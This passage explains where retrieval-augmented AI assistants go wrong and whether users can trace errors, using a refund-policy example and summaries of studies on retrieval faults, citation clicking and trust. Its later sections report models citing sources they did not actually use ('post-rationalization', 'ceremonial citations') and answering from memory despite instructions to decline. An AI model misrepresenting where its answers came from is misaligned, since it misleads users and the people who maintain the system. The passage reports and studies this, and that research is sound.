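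Some evidence suggests that people without special training can learn from explanations of this sort. *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports a controlled study with more than 200 participants. Context-aware systems respond to information from their surroundings, often through rules that their users never see. Participants saw examples of a system at work with different types of automatically generated explanations, then took a test of how well they understood it. Those who read why the system had behaved in a certain way understood it better and trusted it more. Explanations of why it had *not* done something else led to lower understanding, although people still performed adequately.

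This is a problem for diagnosis because people who spot a wrong answer often want to know why they didn't get the right one. The customer with the receipt would probably ask, "Why not 14 days?" A rule-based system can answer well if a 14-day rule exists and one of its conditions wasn't met. If nobody has written that rule, the system can only report that it has no rule for 14 days, and the customer has to work out that it should have one. Lim and colleagues tested understanding, not repair, so their results don't show whether either type of explanation would help someone choose the right fix. The increase in trust is also an advantage only if the system is reliable.

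A faithful trace is most useful to someone who knows, or can look up, the correct answer. A customer who has the receipt can find the faulty rule in a minute and tell the shop which number to check. Without the receipt, the customer would see a clear rule, correctly applied, that gives 30 days, and would have no reason to doubt it.

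## Where can an answer built from retrieved documents go wrong?

A rule-based assistant can list every rule behind an answer such as "30 days". An assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation takes more steps to reach its answer, but usually shows only the finished text and a few links. It can fail in the same ways as a search engine or a language model, and also when information passes between the two.

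### From the question to the answer

In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) divide the system's work into two parts. In the first, before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into passages. Very short passages may not contain a whole answer, while long ones bring in irrelevant text. The system then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

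When the customer asks a question, a language model may first rewrite it using earlier messages, so that "And for shoes?" becomes "refund period for shoes". The system turns the rewritten question into an embedding and looks for passages with similar embeddings. It may also match words, using a formula such as BM25. A second model sometimes reorders the passages, and then the system puts the top few in the language model's context. The language model writes the answer, and many systems add links to the sources.

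A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The customer asks "How long can I wait before returning these shoes?", which becomes (0.6, 0.8). The page "Returning shoes: keep the box" becomes (0.8, 0.6), and "Refund period: 14 days" becomes (0, 1). All three have a length of 1, so the page about the box scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the page with the answer scores only 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. With BM25, a patient customer could at least count the words on each page, but nobody can tell what a number in an embedding stands for by looking at it.

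Here is one possible fault for each step:

| Step | Fault | What the customer sees | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | The customer asked earlier about boots bought in February, and the rewritten question is about February orders | "30 days", with a link to the current policy | Start a new chat and give the purchase date |
| Splitting documents | "Before 1 March: 30 days" and "Later orders: 14 days" end up in separate passages, and the search finds only the one with 30 | "30 days", with a link to the current policy | Split pages at their headings, or let passages overlap |
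| Matching by words | The current policy reads "money back", and only last year's page contains "refund" | "30 days", with a link to last year's page | Add "refund" to the current policy, or match by meaning too |
| Matching by vectors (embeddings) | A page about swapping shoes within 30 days is closest to the question | "30 days", with a link to the page about swaps | Match by words too |
| Choosing the top few | The current policy ranks sixth, and the model receives five passages | "30 days", with a link to last year's page | Pass on more passages, or take down the old page |
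| Writing the answer | The model receives "14 days (30 before 1 March)" and picks 30 | "30 days", with a link to the current policy | Reword the page, or check the answer against it |
| Attaching citations | The model answers correctly, but the system links to last year's page | "14 days", with a link to a page that gives 30 | Check that a page supports the answer before linking to it |

Three of these faults lead the assistant to answer "30 days" and link to the current policy. A customer who opens the link will see that the policy says 14 days and probably conclude that the model misread the page. But if the system split the page badly, the model never received the line with the 14-day limit, so asking it to read more carefully wouldn't help.

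In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe asking a real system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred to the Philippines only as "the country", because the name was in the passage before it. The search scored that passage as irrelevant, and the assistant gave a vague answer about geography and climate.

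Some assistants also let the language model decide what to search for, perhaps several times in a row. Jiao and colleagues distinguish a sensible search that misses the evidence from one the model misdirected, for example by assuming something false. If an assistant wrongly assumes that the shop belongs to a larger chain, it may find the chain's refund policy and quote it accurately.

### Did the search miss the passage, or did the model misuse it?

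Barnett and colleagues drew their list of failure points from three RAG systems, which answered questions about research papers, a university course and biomedicine:

1. The documents don't contain the answer.
2. The passage with the answer ranks too low.
3. The system finds the passage but leaves it out of the context, often because it found too many others.
4. The model receives the passage but fails to extract the answer, typically because other passages contradict it or distract from it.
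5. The answer is in the wrong format.
6. The answer is too general or too specific.
7. The answer is incomplete, although the model had the rest.

The model may not receive the information it needs because the document is missing, the search ranks it too low, or the relevant passage is omitted. The model can also receive the right passage and fail to extract the answer from it. These failures look the same on screen, but a better search engine doesn't help with an extraction failure.

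*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for telling these cases apart. A context is sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a context can be sufficient and wrong. Last year's page, for example, is sufficient to support the answer "30 days", even though that answer is now wrong. A model that gives this answer has used the page correctly, and the error comes from the shop's document collection.

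Joren and colleagues tried five models on a set of difficult questions, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without. These are the wrong answers from three of the models, converted from percentages into counts:

| Model (2024) | Wrong with sufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 of 63 | 19 of 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 of 63 | 21 of 52 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 63 | 8 of 52 |

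Someone who blamed the context for a wrong answer would nearly always have been right with Claude, but right half the time with GPT-4o. All three models are now old and the counts are small, but they show that a rule of thumb learned on one assistant may not work on another.

Models could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer when the context is insufficient. But documents seem to make them less likely to decline. In another of Joren and colleagues' comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents and only 18.6% when it had some.

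### When a page and the model's memory disagree

Suppose the search finds the shop's current policy, "14 days", but the model learned "30 days" from older text. The model may still write 30, even though the shop wants it to follow the page. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which combines findings from more than 150 papers, attributes 8.1% of RAG failures to memory overriding the documents. But the model's memory can also be the better source, for example if the search finds last year's page and the model has learned the new policy.

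The customer can look for clues in the linked policy. If it mentions both 14 and 30, the model may have picked the wrong number. If 30 doesn't appear there, the number probably came from the model's memory or from another passage.

A model can also answer from memory when the documents lack the answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gave three commercial RAG products the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions. Eighteen of the documents did not contain the answer, so a system that relied only on its documents should have declined those questions. Each product received these questions three times, or 54 trials. Google's Gemini product answered 53 times, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, but the gap between their product and OpenAI's was too small to be meaningful. The two competitors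 had also been explicitly instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer.

Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were correct. These concerned public facts that a model could have learned in training. But a model may never have seen a small shop's refund policy, and then it can only offer a common figure. Do Rosario and colleagues didn't test private documents, but they expect more invented answers from them.

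On the other questions, the products were rarely wrong. When they were, users could seldom have spotted the error by checking whether the answer had sources, because CustomGPT.ai cited sources in 98% of its wrong answers and all of Gemini's came with retrieved passages. The search had usually found something, but either the material didn't settle the question or the model misused it.

### How often does each fault occur?

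Leung and colleagues labelled 377 wrong answers from their own system with the earliest step that failed. Searching accounted for 43%, splitting the documents for 20%, reordering the results for 12% and writing the answer for 25%. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026), the needed passage failed to reach the model in only 19 of 100 wrong answers. In 53, the model got an exact detail wrong, such as a command or a version number. *The Deterministic Horizon* falls between the two, with 40.9% of failures in retrieval and 30.9% in generation.

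The counts differ so much partly because the systems differ. The technical assistant used small language models, which may be more prone to copying errors. Leung and colleagues deliberately left their system untuned. When they split the documents more carefully and passed more passages to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors in writing the answer barely changed, from 272 to 288, so their share of wrong answers rose from 33% to 54%. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) likewise suggests that once a system finds the right evidence, the main difficulty is using it properly.

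According to *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), passing on more passages may make the search more likely to succeed but the answer harder to write. If the shop passes on ten passages instead of five, the model will receive the current policy, which ranks sixth, but also four more passages that might mislead it.

The before-and-after figures come from an automatic classifier. Leung and colleagues found that it agreed with human labels on the faulty step only 57.8% of the time, even though it had access to the correct answers and the output of each step. They did all the human labelling themselves because it required expertise in RAG. Developers also have tools such as *RAGExplorer* (2026), which runs a series of checks and assigns each wrong answer one main failure point, but it too needs the correct answer. A customer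 with a receipt has the correct answer but can't see the retrieved passages.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, someone searched Google for "cheese not sticking to pizza", shortly after the company had brought AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, to everyone in the United States. The summary suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce".

People online soon found the likely source. Landymore, in *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*, describes an 11-year-old Reddit comment, almost certainly a joke, that had eight upvotes in a thread called "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". The top comment in the thread, "Too much sauce, bro", gave a much better explanation. According to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*, the joke's author also recommended a brand of school glue.

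People could trace the advice because it was so strange that hardly any other page could have contained it, and the summary had kept much of the wording. The thread was still public, and many people were looking. None of this would help the shop's customer, because "30 days" appears in countless refund policies. The advice was also obviously wrong, so people didn't need evidence like the customer's receipt to start looking.

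Even then, finding the comment didn't show how it had got into the answer. Landymore blamed training models on huge amounts of internet text and pointed to Google's $60 million deal for Reddit's data. Google later wrote in *AI Overviews* that the summaries relied on its search results, not simply on training data, and gave the glue as an example of bad advice from forums. The search closely matched the thread's title, which fits Google's account, but outsiders couldn't check that account. The source matters because deleting the comment could change the answer only if it came from search.

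The same explanation applies to a summary that answered "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly any serious pages discussed the question, but a company that made geology software had republished a satirical article about it, and the summary linked to that copy. A user who checked the link would have found the summary's advice on what looked like a respectable source.

Ordinary users could ignore the glue advice, open other results or report it. They couldn't remove the comment or change how Google treated forums. Google limited its use of satire and of user-written posts that might mislead, and stopped showing summaries for some searches. In June, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) described a report that a search for how much glue to put on pizza still gave the same advice, now citing a news article about the original mistake. News coverage of the error had given the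 search engine more pages about glue and pizza to find. Reporters at Fortune, Roytburg's magazine, then tried several similar searches and got no summary.

### What users make of the hidden steps

Assistants could show users more of these steps. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues had 16 people use four versions of a RAG assistant that searched the web. The first showed only the answer, the second added sources, the third also showed the rewritten query, and the fourth added a yes-or-no check of whether the sources contained the answer. Participants thought aloud while doing tasks such as identifying a mushroom or replacing an ingredient in a recipe.

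Many participants could describe the technology in general terms, as a model that is trained on a lot of internet text and writes an answer. Few could use that knowledge to explain a particular search, and 11 were unclear about how the data, the model and their question combined to produce a response. One participant said the program predicted the next word from its training data, and then said that it looked up resources in a "database". Someone who held both ideas would struggle to tell whether "30 days" came from a page or from the model's training data.

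Participants noticed the sources most, liked them and often used them to check answers. But most didn't realize from the links that the assistant had searched the web. Three people who already knew more about such systems did. Some participants had seen other assistants invent links or add them after writing an answer, so they weren't sure what these links were for.

Degachi and colleagues included the rewritten query to show that the assistant was using earlier messages. Participants didn't infer this from the query, but they found it useful for repeating the search in an ordinary search engine. This could help with diagnosis, because a customer who sees "refund period for February orders" can tell that the assistant misunderstood the question. If the query looks right, they can run it themselves and see whether the current policy comes up.

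Average satisfaction with the assistant was highest, at 5.00 on a seven-point scale, when people saw the answer alone. It was 4.60 with sources, 3.38 with the rewritten query and 4.33 with the support check. Everyone used the four versions in that order, so tiredness or growing suspicion could explain some of the drop. One participant noticed a link that had nothing to do with mushrooms and then wanted to check every other website.

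In 25 of the 133 messages, participants tried to repair a previous answer. In 15 of these, they reworded a question that the assistant hadn't answered. In others, they asked for more specific or shorter answers.

The participants came from the researchers' own network and already used AI assistants for search. They rated their technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and all 14 who gave their education had a master's degree or a doctorate. People with less technical experience would probably find individual searches at least as hard to explain. But web search was still new in AI assistants at the time, and more people may now know about it. Degachi and colleagues didn't plant any faults for participants to find, so the study shows how people pictured the system but not how often they could have traced a wrong answer to the step that caused it.

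## Do people open the citations, and does it help them?

A customer who gets the answer "30 days" with a link to the shop's refund policy can open the link and check. This takes a few seconds and no technical knowledge, but people rarely do it.

### How often people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

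The 1% is approximate. Pew Research Center repeated the searches in April to see what the summaries cited. Some summaries had probably changed by then, and Pew counted only the first three links in each. The true figure may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher for opening sources to look common.

Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, so the gap between 8% and 15% might come from the type of search rather than the summary. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with a browser extension that hid the summaries from 374 people and left them in place for 396. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked through to other sites 0.61 times per search when the extension hid it and 0.38 times when they could see it. The two groups were equally satisfied with Google, and over 95% of participants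 either noticed no change or weren't sure.

These figures count clicks from anywhere on the results page, so they don't show how often people opened the summary's own sources. But people who see a summary visit fewer pages, which gives them fewer chances to notice that a policy has changed.

### Why people say they click more

People report clicking much more often than Pew recorded. In a Reuters Institute survey in six countries, about a third said they often or always click the links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British study by the research company Ipsos for a publishers' association. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for Google's summaries and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search.

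These figures can all be right, because the surveys count people and Pew counted visits. Suppose ten people each see a summary on 30 visits in a month, and three of them open one link each. Then 30% of the people have clicked a link, but only 1% of the visits included a click.

Surveys also ask about habits or intentions. Someone who says they would click may be thinking of a medical question and forgetting the trivial searches they made that morning. Others may give the answer that sounds responsible.

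Even a recorded click isn't always an attempt to check the answer. The customer might open the refund policy to find the returns form. In an experiment with 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that people who trusted AI answers more also clicked more, but spent less time on each answer. This doesn't suggest that people click mainly because they are suspicious, though the measure is rough because it included clicks by people whose answers had no links.

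Not clicking is ambiguous too. About a third of the people in the Ipsos study felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source, and about a third felt no need if they completely distrusted it.

### Explanations and sources pull in different directions

Kim and colleagues tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI assistant. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right on half the questions, but participants weren't told this. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the web.

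This is how often they gave the same answer as Theta:

| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers sounded more likely, and participants agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones.

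Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources increased it by about 6 percentage points when Theta was right and reduced it by 10 when Theta was wrong. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the study doesn't report a significant effect on right answers alone.

When Theta gave both an explanation and sources, agreement with its wrong answers was almost as high as when it gave only the answer. The explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. AI assistants that search the web usually give both.

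Removing the explanations wouldn't necessarily help, though, because people who are less suspicious do better when the assistant is nearly always right. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would answer 74% of questions correctly with both explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone.

Explanations sometimes exposed an error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. On the Brazil question, Theta answered yes but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

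### Does it help to open the source?

Most participants never opened a source. Of the 308, 189 opened none, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. Overall, participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that came with links. Those who did were right more often:

| | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theta gave no sources | 72.7% | 19.5% |
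| Theta gave sources, participant opened none | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Participant opened at least one | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Participants chose whether to click, so the last two rows may partly reflect who was more careful. People who opened a source spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 for those who didn't, and some of them might have done better even without the links.

But even the people who opened a source accepted Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. Perhaps the pages didn't settle the question, or people missed the relevant line, as a customer might miss the paragraph about the 1 March change in a long refund policy.

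The sources were also better than people can count on in everyday use. ChatGPT wrote Theta's answers but supplied no links, so Kim and colleagues sent the same prompts to Perplexity, an AI search engine, asking why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Perplexity returned five to ten sources each time, and they chose three at random. All the sources were real and relevant, and most of their information was accurate, even when the answer above them was wrong. If a shop's AI assistant links to last year's page, a customer who opens it will find "30 days" and may become more confident in the wrong answer.

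This arrangement also means that the links played no part in producing Theta's answers, so participants could use them to find out that Theta was wrong, but not where its mistake came from. People may not make that distinction. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and one said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation".

Those 16 people checked sources much more often, in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT supplied them. Having a researcher listen may have made them more careful. In 11 cases they reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked a source. But they sometimes accepted a wrong answer even after checking the sources.

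### Does the display make a difference?

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four ways of displaying sources. Their 372 participants wrote short essays on policy questions with the help of an AI assistant that searched the web. Every version put small numbered markers in the text, which people could click to read the source. The versions differed in where people saw its title, website and a short extract:

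| Where the details appeared | Times people opened a source | Total reading time | Sources cited in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a list that stayed closed until they clicked a button | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| In a small card when they pointed at a marker | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| In a list below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| In a sidebar, level with the marker | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

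People opened sources most often when the display showed the least information. Many seem to have found a preview sufficient. With the pop-up cards, they cited more than five sources on average but opened a source only about once. A preview might show the shop's customer the title "Refund policy" and the words "30 days", but not the date at the bottom that shows the page is out of date.

As the assistant cited more sources, essays from the sidebar group scored better for critical thinking than essays from the group with the closed list, particularly for combining sources. With few sources, the sidebar group tended to do worse. A language model scored the essays. He and Liu found no significant effect of the display on how much people trusted the assistant.

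In He and Liu's study, participants had to cite at least four sources, so they had more reason to look at them than someone asking about shoes. He and Liu also didn't plant any wrong answers, so their results show how a display changes reading and writing, but not whether it helps people catch a mistake.

Making sources more visible may also persuade people. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), a related experiment that included a group without sources, the sidebar was the only display that increased people's agreement with claims about their topic, which helps them only if the claims are true. Current products often do little to encourage checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes many of the 1,517 references it examined in nine AI chat systems as "static decorations".

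### Trust in links that nobody opens

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. The links were either the top Google results for the answer or random links from other participants' questions, so someone who asked about the moon might get a page about tax.

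Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.7, those with one citation 8.1, and those with five 8.2. The difference between one and five was not significant, so one citation seems to have reassured people about as much as five.

Ding and colleagues counted holding the mouse over a citation's number, which showed the link's address, as checking. Even by that generous standard, participants checked only 10% of the answers that had citations, although 42% of participants checked at least once. Any benefit from the citations in the remaining answers came without anybody looking at where the links led.

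After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but an increase that small could be due to chance. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, but they didn't become more suspicious of the assistant's later answers. A customer who finds that one link is irrelevant may still accept the next answer because it has a link.

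Participants who checked more tended to give lower ratings, whereas in Li and Aral's experiment higher trust was associated with more clicking. The two studies measured different actions, but together they suggest that some people look at sources because they doubt the answer, while others are interested in it and want to read more.

Li and Aral also tested false citations, using Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Links raised people's trust and their willingness to share an answer with a friend. On seven of the questions, the researchers sometimes replaced one link with a broken, invalid or invented one, which made no detectable difference to trust. They left the other two questions unchanged because Google's links for those already included invented ones.

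That may be because the other links in the answer still worked, and a person who doesn't open the false one can't know it is false. In the random condition of Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every link was irrelevant, and the damage to trust was easier to detect. The effect of links in general also varied by topic. In Li and Aral's study, it was significant on only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI.

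Both experiments date from March and April 2024, when AI answers with links were newer. People may since have become more sceptical, or more used to ignoring the links. But citations are still a poor guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources more often than Gemini 3 Pro (in 98% of its answers, compared with 85%) but was right less often (85% of the time, compared with 94%).

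### What people can find out from the page

Opening a source can lead to a diagnosis. In Kim and colleagues' earlier study, a participant who was thinking aloud asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. They accepted the answer at first, then checked some sources and realized that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. After correcting that one assumption, they could work out the right answer.

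Similarly, if the link takes the shop's customer to last year's page and they notice the date, they know the answer is unreliable and can tell the shop which page to replace.

If the page gives 14 days, they have the right answer but still can't tell whether the search or the model went wrong. They may not care, because they can now return their shoes in time, but the next customer will probably get "30 days" as well.

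The experiments provide little evidence of how often people get even that far. Theta's questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the wrong one had the right one, whereas a customer who rejects "30 days" still has to find out that the limit is 14. None of the experiments had people identify the step that caused an error.

Asking again is one of the few ways an ordinary user can try to correct a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question, although Theta never replied. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants wrote one after an answer alone, 47% after an answer with sources, and 26% after an answer with both sources and an explanation.

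## Does a citation show where the answer came from?

A customer who opens the link under "30 days" can check whether the page supports the answer, but not whether the assistant got the answer from that page. The assistant might have remembered the number and linked to last year's page because it happened to give the same number.

Someone deciding whether to believe an answer often needs to know only that the cited page supports it. An employee who wants to stop the assistant from repeating a mistake also needs to know whether the answer came from that page, because they will probably start by changing it.

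### How often cited pages support the answer

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is one of the largest checks of AI assistants' sourcing. Journalists at 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of four assistants and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

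The 31% is a share of answers, not of citations. Journalists gave each answer a single rating for sourcing, which they lowered for unsupported citations but also for missing links or claims about sources that nobody could check. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't back it up. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the name "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine VRT articles but referred to only three, and one of the other six was about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

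The assistants wrote these answers in May and June 2025, so the figures may not describe today's versions. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the study a year later in its coverage of an EBU event.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of Google's AI search summaries in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. A language model compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. Usually no cited page mentioned the claim, but 2.7% of all claims were contradicted by a cited page. For example, one summary described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

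The true rate may be lower because Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on social media, and some weather forecasts had changed by the time the team saved them. If the social media pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that linked to them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

A test by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, had a much worse result, with support for only 67% of claims (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Oumi used difficult factual questions, whereas Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sport. Oumi also compared each claim only with the fragment of the page that Google's link pointed to, so a user who scrolled up might find support that the test missed.

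Oumi could compare answers to 158 questions from before and after Google upgraded the model behind the summaries. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of summaries that were correct and also contained a claim their citations didn't support rose from 37% to 56%.

Even a citation that contradicts the answer can help users diagnose an error. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google linked to the organization's website, which listed Ma, but wrote that there was no record of his induction. Anyone who opened the link could tell that the search had found the right website and that the error came later.

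The page that caused a mistake may also be missing from the links. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved. Webb ran into this problem because Oumi couldn't find out exactly what text Google had given its model.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give a definition with three conditions. A citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if:

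- the document is among those the system retrieved for the model
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

They illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers "Berlin" in all four cases:

| How the model gets to "Berlin" and its citation | Does the document support it? | Did the model use it? | A similar case in the shop |
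|---|---|---|---|
| It reads that Berlin is the capital and cites that document | Yes | Yes | It reads "30 days" on last year's page and cites that page |
| It draws on a document that doesn't state the answer, and cites it | No | Yes | It reads that customers can swap shoes within 30 days, mistakes this for the refund period and cites the page about swaps |
| It already knows the answer and cites a document that agrees | Yes | No | It remembers "30 days" and cites last year's page |
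| It already knows the answer and cites a document that only mentions Berlin, for example its nightlife | No | No | It remembers "30 days" and cites a page about the shop's 30 branches |

Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. A customer who opens the page about branches can see that the citation is wrong, but they can't tell that the citation to last year's page was post-rationalized, because it looks exactly like the faithful one.

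The citation to the page about swaps isn't faithful under this definition, because the page doesn't support the answer. The citation would still help an employee looking for the fault, since it leads to the page that caused the wrong answer.

Some systems write the whole answer first and search for sources afterwards. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added this way unfaithful by design, however well the sources fit the answer. Citations that a model adds as it writes may be faithful, but aren't guaranteed to be.

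### Planting words in other passages

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the question again, with the doctored passage in its context.
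4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the doctored passage for that statement.

A passage on another subject doesn't become evidence about penguins when somebody adds "Emperor penguin" to it. A model that cites it anyway is probably matching words. How often this happened depended on where the researchers put the words:

| Where they planted the words | How often the model cited the doctored passage |
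|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model hadn't cited | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's summary gives the rate of unfaithful citations as "up to 57%", the highest of the three results. That figure counts only answers in which the model repeated the original statement, which happened in 63–70% of cases. As a share of all the tests with relevant, uncited passages, the rate would be roughly 36–40%. The 57% figure describes how the model responded to doctored passages, so it doesn't show that 57% of the model's everyday citations are unfaithful.

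### Four words about Heath Ledger

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked it who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him.

Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, didn't mention Ledger or the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of the passage and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

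They also added a control. A model might sometimes cite the other passage even if nobody had planted anything there, so they subtracted that rate:

effect of planting = planted rate − control rate

On one set of questions, the model cited the doctored passage for 52 of 371 claims. Without the planted words, it cited that passage for none of them:

52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0% − 0% = 14.0 percentage points

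The control had to be zero here. Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the model hadn't cited for the claim, and they ran the model without randomness, so deleting the four words restored the original text and the original answer.

The control made much more difference when they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Of the 69 new answers, 58 (84%) cited the doctored passage somewhere, but all 69 original answers had cited it too, so planting the words had reduced the number. Nine of the 69 new answers cited it for the claim itself, compared with none in the control.

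For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the effect varied between the four sets of questions:

| Questions | Claims that followed the planted words | Effect of planting |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0 points |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1 points |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8 points |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9 points |

The first three sets use passages from Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains RAGTruth's low figure.

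They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None of the three was significantly less likely to follow the planted words, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 points more likely to do so on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points, but it could have missed small improvements.

Khan and Bhuyan blame the reward, which depends mainly on the final answer and never on whether the model cites the passage it used. They gave every model the same five passages instead of letting the agents search. Training might affect citations differently when an agent chooses its own sources.

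### Why 57% and 14% don't compare

It would be a mistake to conclude that citations became four times more faithful between the two studies. Almost everything about the tests was different:

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 104 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
| Planted words | A short statement that the model had marked as coming from a source | Four consecutive words, chosen by their length |
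| Citations in a sentence | Several allowed | Exactly one |
| Answers counted | Only those that repeated the statement | All, whether or not the planted words reappeared |
| Result for relevant, uncited passages | 57% | 2.9% to 14.8% |

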